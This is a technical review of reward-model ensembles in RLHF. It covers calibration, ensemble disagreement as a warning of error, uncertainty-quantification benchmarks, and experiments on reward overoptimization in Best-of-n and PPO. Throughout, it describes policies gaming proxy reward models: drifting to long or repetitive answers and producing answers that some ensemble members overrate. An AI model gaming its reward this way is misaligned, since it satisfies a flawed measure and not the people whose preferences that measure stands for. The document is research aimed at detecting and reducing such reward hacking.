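There is less evidence about calibration. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, averaging lowered the preference loss on RewardBench from 0.492 to 0.466. This loss depends on both accuracy and calibration, so the drop doesn't by itself show that calibration improved.

Gleave and Irving found that their ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated, and that calibration improved with larger models and more training data. They did not compare ensembles with single models, so averaging may not have improved calibration.

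Averaging should help if the ensemble's members are overconfident and hurt if they are already too cautious, because the average is less extreme than the most confident member's prediction. For example, if two members give an answer a 95% and a 55% chance of being preferred, averaging the probabilities gives 75%, while averaging the underlying scores gives about 83%. Taking the minimum can make predictions too cautious, as Ahmed and colleagues found with three heads.

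Averaging also can't recover information that the labels leave out. Hahami and colleagues point out that ordinary training treats a preference held with 51% confidence exactly like one held with 99%, which they say degrades calibration. They recommend using the annotator's confidence as the label and training the model to minimize the squared difference between that confidence and its predicted probability.

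Ensembles can also represent disagreement between people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) builds ensembles whose members' votes match the share of annotators who prefer each answer. If 70% of annotators prefer an answer, a single model that always picks the majority's answer has a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. Three members voting two to one would predict 67%, with an error of about 0.001. Ensembles of two to four members beat the best possible single model of this kind on every dataset. But an ordinary reward model can also predict a 70% probability, so the result doesn't show that ensembles are better calibrated than ordinary reward models.

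### Whether disagreement finds the errors

Gleave and Irving ran the main early test in 2022, using reward models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters that judged summaries. Human labels are noisy, so a prediction that conflicts with one label isn't necessarily bad. Gleave and Irving therefore trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They drew new labels from these probabilities and trained ensembles on a subset of the data.

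For each comparison, Gleave and Irving measured the ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its predicted probabilities and the true ones, and its disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities. The rank correlation between error and disagreement rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. By extrapolation, they suggest that thousands of members might be enough for good estimates.

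They also tried using disagreement between ensemble members for active learning, which means choosing the most informative comparisons for people to label. For each new label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one. One method picked the comparison with the most disagreement, another picked the one whose predicted probability was closest to 50%, and a third used a randomly chosen ensemble member to pick. After 4,096 labels, none of these methods was significantly more accurate than picking at random.

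A predicted probability near 50% often means that people themselves disagree, so one more label teaches the model little. Disagreement between ensemble members should avoid this problem, because it reflects what the model has yet to learn. Gleave and Irving therefore blame poor uncertainty estimates, which they suspect stem from the shared pretrained model. In an earlier study without a pretrained language model, active learning with ensembles worked in about three quarters of the robot-control and Atari tasks.

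Gleave and Irving did not test this explanation by pretraining several models. Eisenstein and colleagues later did, and found that separately pretrained members generalize better, which supports the explanation. Gleave and Irving also note that summarization is a narrow task, in which random selection may already be hard to beat.

Disagreement within the ensemble seems to be about as weak a warning of error in Formenti and colleagues' more recent study as in the earlier one, although the two studies define error differently. The newer results look better at first because accuracy fell from 92.0% in the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement to 59.4% in the tenth with the most. But the AUROC was 0.670, which, with an overall error rate of 24.3%, is equivalent to a rank correlation of about 0.25 between disagreement and whether the prediction was wrong.

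A simpler signal, how close the average probability is to 50%, identified errors better than disagreement did. When Formenti and colleagues ranked comparisons by this signal, the AUROC rose to 0.707, and 47.5% of the top tenth were errors, compared with 40.6% for disagreement. A single reward model also provides a probability, so this signal doesn't require an ensemble. However, many of the errors it finds may be near-ties, which more training data would not fix.

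The ensemble was also wrong on 8% of the comparisons where its members agreed most. Afrin and Shihab argue that filtering by disagreement therefore needs either an outside check on errors or a model of how disagreement relates to the errors members share.

Sun and colleagues found that disagreement among reward models gave no useful signal on unfamiliar material. Their five models disagreed about as much on ordinary chat as on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. They measured disagreement by the spread of scores for single answers. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that this spread is ambiguous because it includes differences in the models' zero points. Gleave and Irving, and Formenti and colleagues, used the variance of preference probabilities, in which these differences cancel. The choice of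 measure may therefore explain some of Sun and colleagues' negative result.

Disagreement can rise while errors become less common. Formenti and colleagues trained two policies against their ensemble. The first generated an answer meant to keep disagreement low, and the second was given that answer and generated an alternative meant to make the members disagree. On new prompts, training raised the average variance from 0.0051 to 0.0139, but the ensemble scored the wrong answer higher in 19.4% of the trained policies' pairs, compared with 34.3% of the untrained policies' pairs.

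Disagreement was still informative within the new pairs. The ensemble was wrong on 29.7% of those with disagreement above a high threshold, which only a tenth of the untrained policies' pairs exceeded. Pairs that were both above the threshold and wrongly predicted made up 9.6% of the trained policies' pairs and 4.4% of the untrained policies' pairs. The method could therefore help developers find comparisons worth labeling, but Formenti and colleagues did not test whether retraining on them improved the ensemble.

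### Comparing kinds of ensemble

*RewardUQ* compares the widest range of methods. It tests an ensemble of 20 small neural-network heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, and two methods that need only one trained model.

The first method trains a policy directly on preferences and scores an answer higher the more training has raised its probability. Randomly switching off parts of the network's last hidden state (dropout) 20 times gives 20 rewards for each answer, and their spread measures the uncertainty.

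The second, a Bayesian linear head, trains one linear head on a frozen backbone. It then estimates how well the training data determines the head's weights in each direction. With φ for an answer's features, the uncertainty is

u = √(φᵀH⁻¹φ)

where H is a matrix that is large in directions in which the training comparisons vary a lot. An answer whose features point in a direction that the comparisons rarely covered gets a high uncertainty.

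The team used backbones from Qwen 3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and Skywork-Reward-V2 (0.6 to 8 billion). They limited the LoRA and dropout methods to backbones of at most 4 billion parameters because these methods need more compute. They tuned every method on UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons) and repeated the training on the Skywork (about 77,000) and Tulu 3 (about 273,000) datasets. All final tests used RewardBench.

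To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* gives each answer an interval, which extends from its reward by a multiple of its uncertainty in both directions. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. With T for the number of right predictions, F for wrong ones, and CT and CF for the confident predictions among them, the ranking score is

CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T)

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right and is confident in 60 of its right predictions and 10 of its wrong ones. Its score is 60/84 − 10/36, or about 0.44. If it were confident in every prediction, its score would be 80/84 − 20/36, or about 0.40, and if it were never confident, its score would be zero. A model therefore scores higher if it is less confident when it is wrong.

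The ranking depends partly on the interval settings, because the multiple is 2 for the head ensembles and dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. The intervals can also overlap when all members agree on which answer is better. Suppose three heads score two answers 3 and 2, 1 and 0, and −1 and −2. Each head scores the first answer one point higher, but the prediction counts as unconfident. Centering the scores reduces this problem, but the appendix shows that the tuned head ensembles used no centering on three of the ten backbones.

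The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it did worse than the head ensemble after training on UltraFeedback. *RewardUQ* has no ordinary reward model as a baseline. The Bayesian head is the closest substitute, because its reward is the output of a single linear head trained with a penalty on large weights. Its strong results give little reason to expect 20 heads to predict preferences more accurately than one, although the ranking score also depends on confidence.

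The choice and size of the starting model mattered more than the method. Starting from a model already trained as a reward model led to higher accuracy and more predictions that were both confident and correct. The Bayesian head and the head ensembles depended more on that prior training than the LoRA ensembles did. Gains in the ranking score diminished with larger starting models, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

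Calibration differed less between methods, with errors typically below 0.10. A similar measure for the upper and lower bounds of the predicted probabilities was typically below 0.04, but rose sharply for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. Calibration was similar across methods partly because tuning first applied a limit of 0.05 on the calibration error, then compared ranking scores.

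*RewardUQ* leaves out Best-of-n and PPO so that details of policy training don't obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Its results therefore can't show which method best resists overoptimization, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to that.

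## The 2024 comparison of full, linear-layer and LoRA ensembles

Zhang and colleagues compared a single reward model with three-member full, linear-layer and LoRA ensembles. They used each to improve the same language model's answers, then had GPT-4 judge them.

### Models, data and training

The policy and most of the data came from AlpacaFarm. The policy was SFT10k, Meta's Llama-7B fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. The reward models also started from SFT10k.

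There were two sets of preference labels for SFT10k's answers to a pool of about 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers provided one set. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) created the other in *AlpacaFarm* by prompting several OpenAI models in 13 ways to imitate a crowd, then reversing 25% of the choices at random. They added this noise because policies showed overoptimization when trained on human labels, but not when trained on the labels of a single, consistent GPT-4 annotator.

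Because of the noise, the simulated labels only weakly reflect human preferences. Without it, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). Reversing a quarter of the choices lowers the simulated annotators' agreement to 0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 35%, or about 58%.

Every reward model trained on both the simulated and the human labels, but the LoRA ensemble used the simulated labels in its first training stage and the human labels in its second.

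For Best-of-n, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50, 100 or 200 answers per prompt and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. By the standard formula, these sample sizes give KL divergences of 2.9 to 4.3 nats, and the largest is about half the maximum that Coste and colleagues reached. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues used five seeds and evaluated the policy every 100 training steps. In the main experiments, they averaged the ensemble members' scores.

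### What a win rate on AlpacaEval measures

The main measure was the win rate on AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark that grew out of AlpacaFarm. It has 805 instructions from five public test sets. The win rate is the share of instructions on which GPT-4 prefers the policy's answer to one from Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family.

In a similar evaluation by Dubois and colleagues, using a reward model raised the win rate by eight to ten percentage points, which gives an idea of the range in which ensembles could make a difference. SFT10k had a win rate of 36.7%. Best-of-n with a single reward model and n = 1,024 raised it to 45.0%, and PPO raised it to 46.8%.

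In the earlier worked example with n = 100, averaging three ensemble members raised the expected gain in quality by about 6% if their errors had a correlation of 0.7, and by about 23% if their errors were uncorrelated. For a gain of eight points, this suggests an ensemble might add roughly half a point to two points. A single run on 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so detecting such a difference takes repeated runs. Repeating runs with new seeds doesn't test whether the result would hold on other instructions.

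Automatic win rates work well for ranking methods that differ a lot. Across the methods and models Dubois and colleagues tested, the simulated ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, but the rankings differed for some close pairs. SFT10k had a higher win rate than a version trained on 52,000 demonstrations when people were the judges (44.3% to 40.7%), but a lower one when the judges were simulated (36.7% to 39.2%). If two kinds of ensemble differ by only two or three points, human judges might rank them in the opposite order.

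GPT-4's judgments are also less reliable when two answers are close. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of very similar answers in both orders. It gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. Judging correctness can be even harder. With one common judging prompt, the newer GPT-4o picked the right answer in 56.6% of the difficult pairs in *JudgeBench* (2024), compared with 50% for guessing.

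Dubois and colleagues found that both crowdworkers and simulated judges preferred longer answers. SFT10k's answers averaged 278 characters, while the answers that Best-of-16 selected averaged 570. Zhang and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so part of the ensembles' advantage could also come from choosing longer answers.

### Results on AlpacaEval

All the ensembles had higher win rates than the single reward model. In Best-of-n, the full ensemble and the LoRA ensemble did best. In PPO, the LoRA ensemble did best, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the full ensemble because PPO would have required loading several 7-billion-parameter reward models at once. They plot the win rates with standard errors but don't list the numbers.

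The standard errors for the full ensemble may be too small. Zhang and colleagues list ten seeds for training reward models, but ten separate ensembles of three would need 30 models. If they built the ensembles from only ten models, some ensembles shared members, so the results would vary less than results from independent ensembles.

The linear-layer ensemble's advantage over the single model is surprising because the average of three linear heads is itself a linear head. The random starting weights may explain it. The reward models trained for only one epoch at a low learning rate, so each head may have kept much of its random start, and averaging would cancel part of that randomness. If so, a single head with smaller starting weights might do as well.

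Zhang and colleagues also tried the lower confidence bound with several penalty strengths, for both the linear-layer and the LoRA ensemble. Its win rates did not differ significantly from those of the ensemble mean. This is a limited test of conservative scoring, because the penalty requires the members' scores to share a common zero point, and the paper does not describe a step that ensures this.

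### The MT-Bench table

The second benchmark was MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues designed to test conversation. It has 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding, and each question has a follow-up. For example, one task is to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the follow-up is to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with "A". GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10.

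Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But they warn that grading answers one at a time may miss subtle differences that a direct comparison would reveal. When grading mathematics with the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 tests.

Zhang and colleagues report these scores for the policies at the end of PPO training:

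| Ensemble, as labeled in the paper | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ens. of Single" | 4.70 ± 0.12 | 3.63 ± 0.22 | 4.16 ± 0.14 |
| Linear-layer | 4.73 ± 0.22 | 3.67 ± 0.19 | 4.20 ± 0.10 |
| LoRA-based | 4.86 ± 0.09 | 3.84 ± 0.19 | 4.35 ± 0.12 |

The LoRA ensemble has the highest score in every column, but the differences are small. Its average is 0.15 points above the linear-layer ensemble's, or 24 points in total over 160 graded answers.

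The paper doesn't define the ± values. If they are standard errors, like the shaded areas in its AlpacaEval plots, the LoRA ensemble leads each of the other two rows by about one standard error of the difference. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. If they are standard deviations across five PPO runs, the leads are 2.1 and 2.3 standard errors. A t-test with five runs per method requires about 2.3 for significance at the 5% level, so the evidence would still be borderline. The linear-layer ensemble's lead of 0.04 over the first row is negligible either way.

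The label on the first row is also puzzling. "Ensemble of single reward models" is the paper's name for a full ensemble, but Zhang and colleagues write that they could not run PPO with one. The row most likely shows the single reward model under the wrong label. The AlpacaEval experiments with PPO compared a single model, a linear-layer ensemble and a LoRA ensemble, which would match the three rows, and the paper describes the two sets of results as consistent. If the label is wrong, the table shows a small advantage for LoRA over a single model and almost none for linear heads. If it is right, the table has no single-model baseline, and the text is wrong about what they could run. The table is therefore poor evidence about how full ensembles perform in PPO.

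### Did the adapters cause the LoRA ensemble's lead?

Besides using adapters, the LoRA ensemble finished training on human labels alone, whereas the paper describes no such order for the other reward models. If they trained on a mixture of human and simulated labels, the noisy simulated labels influenced them until the end of training.

The source of the labels can matter a great deal. Dubois and colleagues trained one PPO policy with human labels and another with noisy simulated labels, then had people compare each policy's outputs with Davinci003's. The policy trained with human labels won 55% of its comparisons and the other won 43%, slightly less than the 44% that SFT10k won before any PPO. The effect could be smaller in Zhang and colleagues' experiment because they used GPT-4 as the judge. But a reward model that learns from the better labels last plausibly has an advantage even without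 an ensemble.

The LoRA members also used a different learning rate when training on human labels, a constant 0.00005, compared with 0.000003 and a gradual decline for the other reward models. LoRA often needs a higher rate because it changes far fewer weights, so this may have been a sensible choice, but it could have affected the results.

A single reward model with one adapter, trained in the same two stages, would have helped show whether the LoRA ensemble's lead came from the training schedule or from combining several members. Training the full ensemble on the simulated labels first and the human labels second would also help, because the full ensemble tied with the LoRA ensemble in Best-of-n without that possible advantage.

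### Better answers and prediction error

Zhang and colleagues say their ensembles estimate rewards more accurately and therefore improve alignment, but they measured only the improvement in alignment. They report no accuracy on held-out comparisons for any of the reward models, so their claim of more accurate rewards is an inference from the better answers. *RewardUQ* also notes that Zhang and colleagues compared only downstream performance and did not examine the uncertainty estimates.

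The inference is plausible but not certain. A reward model can produce higher win rates because it favors long answers, as the judge does, even if it predicts human preferences no better. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons can also stay the same while the scores of unusual answers improve, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with separately pretrained ensemble members. Researchers could test the inference directly by collecting human preferences between answers that the single model and the ensemble rank differently, especially among the top few of 200 candidates.

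Other work provides some evidence that ensembles are more accurate. Zhai and colleagues' LoRA ensemble on Llama2-7B was more accurate than a single, fully fine-tuned model, but the two differed in training method as well as number of members.

### Later comparisons

In a later PPO experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, three linear heads reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that linear heads did worse than the full ensemble in Best-of-n. Ahmed and colleagues took the lowest score instead of the mean, because they consider it simpler and better suited to uncertainty from limited data. The minimum can use differences between heads that averaging removes, which might explain why their linear heads did about as well as separate models. The two studies also used different model sizes, labels and measures, so their results don't necessarily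 conflict.

The LoRA ensemble's lead might also shrink if both kinds of ensemble started from an existing reward model instead of SFT10k. In *RewardUQ*, starting from a reward model helped heads more than adapters, but those heads used a frozen backbone. Zhang and colleagues trained the backbone of their linear-layer ensemble, so it should depend less on the starting model.

A more recent experiment supports their findings about averaging. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) also used AlpacaFarm, with reward models built on TinyLlama-1.1B. They ran PPO with four-member full ensembles and three combination rules. They mainly studied a different design, a single reward model merged from several sub-networks called experts, and used GPT-4.1 nano to compare its policies with the others.

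The table shows the win rate of the merged model's policy minus its loss rate, in percentage points, for versions trained with four and six routed experts active at a time. A lower number means a stronger opponent.

| Opponent | Lead with four experts | Lead with six experts |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before PPO | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| PPO with a single reward model | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| PPO with the ensemble mean | −5.3 | 4.4 |
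| PPO with the variance penalty | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| PPO with the ensemble minimum | 17.4 | 16.8 |

The policy trained with the ensemble mean was the strongest opponent in both columns, well ahead of the one trained with a single reward model. This fits Zhang and colleagues' findings that averaging several reward models improves answers and that conservative scoring adds nothing. The policy trained with the minimum did worst, which suggests that Ahmed and colleagues' choice of rule doesn't always help.

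The comparison is indirect because Fu and Xue never compared the ensemble policies directly with one another or with the single-model policy. They also give no error estimates for these results. The single model was a weak baseline, since PPO against it apparently did not improve the policy.

Fu and Xue also measured accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. The single reward model was right 44.6% of the time, and the three ensemble rules were right 54.6% to 55.0% of the time. Since the single model did worse than guessing, the ten-point gain probably overstates how much ensembles improve on a competent reward model.

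Fu and Xue also cite Zhang and colleagues as finding that LoRA ensembles resist reward hacking better than linear-layer ones, but they did not test either type themselves. The 2024 experiments showed higher win rates for the LoRA ensemble, which is weaker evidence. The experiments didn't compare the learned reward with an independent measure of quality as optimization increased, so the higher win rates could simply reflect a better reward model at every stage.

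### How well the results carry over to newer models

The models in the 2024 comparison performed modestly even for their time. On AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues' PPO policy had a win rate of 44%, compared with 89% for the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues' policies all scored below 5 out of 10 on MT-Bench. A reward model that improves these policies' short, simple answers might not help as much with a stronger policy, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

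Reward models now also learn from much more data. Zhang and colleagues had roughly 20,000 preference labels, while Skywork-Reward-V2 trained on about 26 million comparisons. More data should reduce the errors that differ between ensemble members, so an ensemble could help less at this scale, unless optimization takes the policy far beyond what the comparisons cover.

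## Tests of overoptimization against a stronger reward model

Testing whether ensembles are harder to exploit, and not just more accurate, requires measuring true quality repeatedly as optimization gets stronger. Coste and colleagues did this for full ensembles in 2023, using the gold-model method of Gao and colleagues. Theirs was the first study of ensembles as a defense against overoptimization in RLHF for language models, and several later studies have used the same kinds of ensemble as baselines.

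### How the 2023 experiments worked

The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. The gold model was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences. The proxy reward models were also Pythia models, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters.

1. Coste and colleagues fine-tuned the policy and the proxies' underlying language models on 10,000 demonstrations.
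2. A fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model's scores determined which answer counted as preferred.
3. For a second version of the data, the team made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people.
4. They trained five proxies for five epochs on all the data. Only the starting weights of the linear head and the order of the data differed between the five.
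5. They optimized against the mean, the minimum or the variance-penalized score of the five proxies, and also against each proxy alone.

The proxies' validation accuracy was between 60% and 75%. If the validation labels contained the same 25% noise, even a perfect copy of the gold model would have scored about 75%.

### Best-of-n results

With the 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, the ensembles' gold score at n = 12,500 was up to about 30% higher than the average for single proxies. With noisy labels, it was up to about 75% higher (the paper's abstract gives 70%). In the noisy setting, the ensemble mean's gold score eventually fell as n grew, but the scores for the two conservative rules did not. The clean-label experiment was a weaker test, because Coste and colleagues had found overoptimization hard to observe in Best-of-n without added noise.

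The percentage gains are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a 75% gain, but if every score were 10 points higher, the same rise would be a 3% gain. The paper's appendix reports a clearer measure, the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the ensemble's answer has a higher gold score than a single proxy's answer. In the noisy experiment with 44-million-parameter proxies, the win rate was 57.8% for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. The mean won almost as often as the two conservative rules, so its decline was either still small at n = 12,500 or came from large losses on a few prompts.

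The next table shows win rates for the smallest and largest proxies, again with noisy labels.

| Proxy size | Method | Ensemble mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

If the ensemble's outputs were equal in quality to those it is compared with, its win rate would be 50%. In Best-of-n, most of its advantage over that baseline comes from averaging, while in PPO more than half comes from penalizing disagreement between members. This makes sense if PPO moves the policy further from the training data, where a single member's overestimate does more damage.

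Single proxies also differed in how easily Best-of-n could exploit them, and validation loss did not predict these differences. The proxy with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did. A developer who trained five reward models and kept the one with the lowest validation loss could therefore have picked a bad one, whereas using an ensemble removes the need to pick a single model.

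### PPO results

Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization over 3,000 PPO steps but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it, with no notable loss in gold score. A single proxy trained on noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2, and its final gold score was much lower as a result. At every KL weight tested, the conservative rules did at least as well as the single-proxy average, and their advantage was largest when the weight was small. The ensemble mean needed a larger KL penalty than the conservative rules and, with noisy labels, did best at a weight of 0.1.

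Coste and colleagues chose the best KL weight for each method by its final gold score. Developers have no gold score, so a method that works across many KL weights is more useful than one that needs exactly the right weight.

With a KL weight of only 0.01, PPO must have stopped far short of the theoretical optimum, so the result depends partly on how long training lasted. To check this, the team extended the noisy experiment to 10,000 steps, and the ensembles' gold scores remained stable. They conclude that ensembles remove the need to stop training early, which is a strong claim to base on one proxy size and one KL weight.

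The KL divergences in the PPO experiments cannot be compared with those for Best-of-n. Coste and colleagues estimate PPO's divergence as half the average squared log-ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities. This is accurate only when the two policies are close. If the log-ratio were 17 for every answer, the true divergence would be 17 nats, but the estimate would be about 145.

Sample answers suggest what the gold score measures. One prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle. The PPO policy trained on a single proxy named Seattle-Tacoma International Airport, then repeated with small variations that it was a major hub. The two policies trained with conservative ensemble scoring wrote more varied answers, but one put the airport 43 miles away and the other put it 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south of downtown, so the repetitive answer, which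 said 10 miles, was the closest. In this example, the ensembles reduced repetition but did not make the facts more reliable.

### Disagreement, ensemble size and scale

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the five ensemble members' scores during PPO. With clean labels, the variance started low and roughly tripled when the policy trained on the mean score, but rose only slightly under the variance penalty. With noisy labels, it started much higher, then grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score and about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1.

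The growth under the mean suggests that the policy was finding answers that only some members overrated. The small growth under the variance penalty is less informative, because the policy was trained to keep the variance low and could have done so by finding answers that all members overrated. The gold scores rule this out as the main effect in these experiments.

Performance jumped when the ensemble grew from three members to four, then changed little. The variance formula predicts a smoother curve, since three members achieve 67% of the possible error reduction, four achieve 75%, and five achieve 80%. With so few proxies, the jump might reflect the quality of the particular model added fourth. Most of the PPO comparisons also used only one random seed. The strength of the variance penalty, λ, mattered less, and most reasonable values worked well.

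*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why adding ensemble members has diminishing returns. If the proxy reward models are unbiased, the gold reward of a policy trained on the average of k of them approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√k. Halving the remaining gap can therefore take four times as many members.

The ensembles kept their advantage when Coste and colleagues changed the size of the proxies or the amount of training data. Even the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, about as large as the policy, gave better results in an ensemble with conservative scoring than alone. PPO changed the policy more slowly with these proxies, so the team doubled training to 6,000 steps, and the difference between ensembles and single proxies became clearer. The ensembles also kept their advantage when the team raised the share of wrong labels to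 35%.

These results show that ensembles can add to the gains from larger models and more data. The team did not test a single proxy with 220 million parameters, so it is unclear whether five 44-million-parameter proxies are better than one of that size.

### What a simulated judge can and cannot show

The gold model replaces 12.5 million human judgments in the largest Best-of-n test. It also supplies the training labels, so researchers know exactly what the proxy models were supposed to learn and can choose how many labels to corrupt.

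But the corrupted labels are wrong at random, unlike most human mistakes. If a random quarter of the labels are wrong, most labels for any kind of comparison are still right, and a reward model with enough data could learn the gold model's ranking. Annotators who tend to prefer longer answers repeat the same mistake, so a reward model trained on more of their labels learns it more reliably. Random label errors are therefore a favorable test for ensembles, since the resulting mistakes are more likely to differ between members.

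The gold model's own errors also affect the results, and the effect depends on whether the proxies were trained on its labels. Afrin and Shihab analyze a judge that was not used in training and whose errors are independent of the members' errors. When members are compared with such a judge, each one seems to make the judge's errors in addition to its own, so the judge's noise looks like an error that all members share.

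A noisy judge makes the ensemble look less useful than it is. Suppose five members each have an error variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, and the judge's own error has a variance of 0.5. Averaging the members reduces the true error variance from 1 to 0.6, or by 40%. Measured against the judge, the variance falls from 1.5 to 1.1, or by 27%, and the members' errors appear to have a correlation of 0.67. The judge's error doesn't affect how much the members disagree with each other.

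Afrin and Shihab propose correcting this with two judges. For each answer, researchers measure one member's error against the first judge and another member's error against the second. The covariance between these two sets of errors equals the true covariance if the judges' mistakes are independent of each other and of the members' errors. This independence is most plausible if the judges work differently, for example, if one is a program that checks answers exactly and the other is a separate language model.

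In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, the bias can go the other way. The proxies were trained on the gold model's labels, so they may have learned its mistakes too. If the gold model overrates confident but false answers, proxies that do the same count as accurate. The experiment then hides the shared error and makes the ensemble look more reliable than human judges would find it. The answers about Seattle's airport could be a small example, since labels from a gold model that doesn't penalize wrong distances can't train the proxies to penalize them.

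Gold-model experiments are therefore good evidence of whether an ensemble stays closer than a single reward model to the gold model that labeled its training data, but weaker evidence of whether people would prefer the resulting answers.

### Ensembles as baselines in later studies

Later experiments with larger models were less favorable to ensembles. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Alpaca-7B as the policy and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the gold model. They tested proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Their four-member ensembles used either the minimum score or the variance penalty.

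Most of the baselines still overoptimized, and Dai and colleagues attribute the ensembles' failures to members that overrate the same unfamiliar answers. Answers grew almost to the maximum length with the variance penalty, as they did with a single proxy reward model, but stayed shorter when the reward was the lowest score from any member.

This does not necessarily contradict the 2023 results, in which conservative scoring eliminated overoptimization in PPO only when combined with a small KL penalty. Dai and colleagues do not mention a KL penalty when describing their ensemble baselines. If they used none, their experiment does not test the combination that worked best in 2023.

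Dai and colleagues instead propose a method that limits the policy to text resembling the reward model's training data. Their reward model also learns to predict the next token of the answers in that data, and policy training assigns a very low value to any token with a predicted probability below 0.01%. In three PPO runs, single proxies agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons when the policy's answer contained no such tokens, but on only 58% to 62% when it did. This supports the view that unfamiliar answers cause much of the overoptimization. The method kept improving the gold score at all three proxy sizes.

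Dai and colleagues also ran a test without a gold model. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on an existing preference dataset and used GPT-4o to compare the policies' answers. The table shows how often each trained policy beat the initial one.

| Training method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a single reward model | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the ensemble minimum | 53.2% | 51.8% |
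| Behavior-supported method | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The ensemble's policy stayed slightly ahead of the initial policy, while the single reward model's policy fell behind it. But most of the reported win rates are close to multiples of 1/252, which suggests a test set of about 250 prompts and a standard error of around three percentage points. The declines in the first two rows could therefore be due to chance. The behavior-supported method's lead over the initial policy is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

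Fu and Xue also compared their merged reward model with four-member ensembles during PPO, using a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The gold score of a policy trained on a single TinyLlama reward model rose early and then collapsed. Merged models trained with four or six active experts generally led to higher gold scores than the ensembles. The curve for the version with two active experts crossed that of the ensemble mean.

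The result of one of these comparisons depended on the judge. The gold model generally scored the four-expert version's policy above the ensemble mean's, but GPT-4.1 nano preferred the ensemble mean's policy. The gold model in this study was trained on the same human preference data as the models it judged, so it may have shared some of their errors.

Higher accuracy on a benchmark did not guarantee a better policy. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the mean of five reward models was slightly more accurate on RewardBench than a single model that predicts a distribution of rewards, but the policy trained with the single model and a penalty on uncertainty had the highest peak win rate.

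Such mixed results may arise partly because disagreement is informative only about unusual answers. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter proxies with different seeds on the labels of a 70-billion-parameter gold model. On answers from the initial policy, the correlation between the proxies' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05. They also trained another policy to write answers that the first proxy scored highly and the second scored poorly. On those answers, the correlation was −0.70.

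A penalty on disagreement may thus add little but noise early in training and become useful only once the policy produces answers unfamiliar to the reward models. But the second correlation probably overstates the penalty's usefulness. Bukharin and colleagues use the same symbol for plain disagreement and for the first proxy's score minus a multiple of the second's. If they used the latter, some of the correlation reflects the second proxy's ability to detect bad answers. They also searched for answers that only one proxy overrates, which are the ones an ensemble can catch.

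Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would still help when developers repeatedly collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, with the same 7-billion-parameter gold model and a smaller Pythia policy. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled the answers, and a new proxy learned from the labels. The ensemble combined the proxies from all rounds so far.

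With 70-million-parameter proxies, the ensemble mean was not significantly better than the latest proxy alone. Training one new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. With 160-million-parameter proxies, the ensemble mean and minimum improved the most and came close to that result by the fourth round. The older members were trained on earlier policies' answers, so they were probably less accurate on the current policy's answers, which would weaken the ensemble. The study is therefore weak evidence about an ensemble whose members are all retrained on the newest data.

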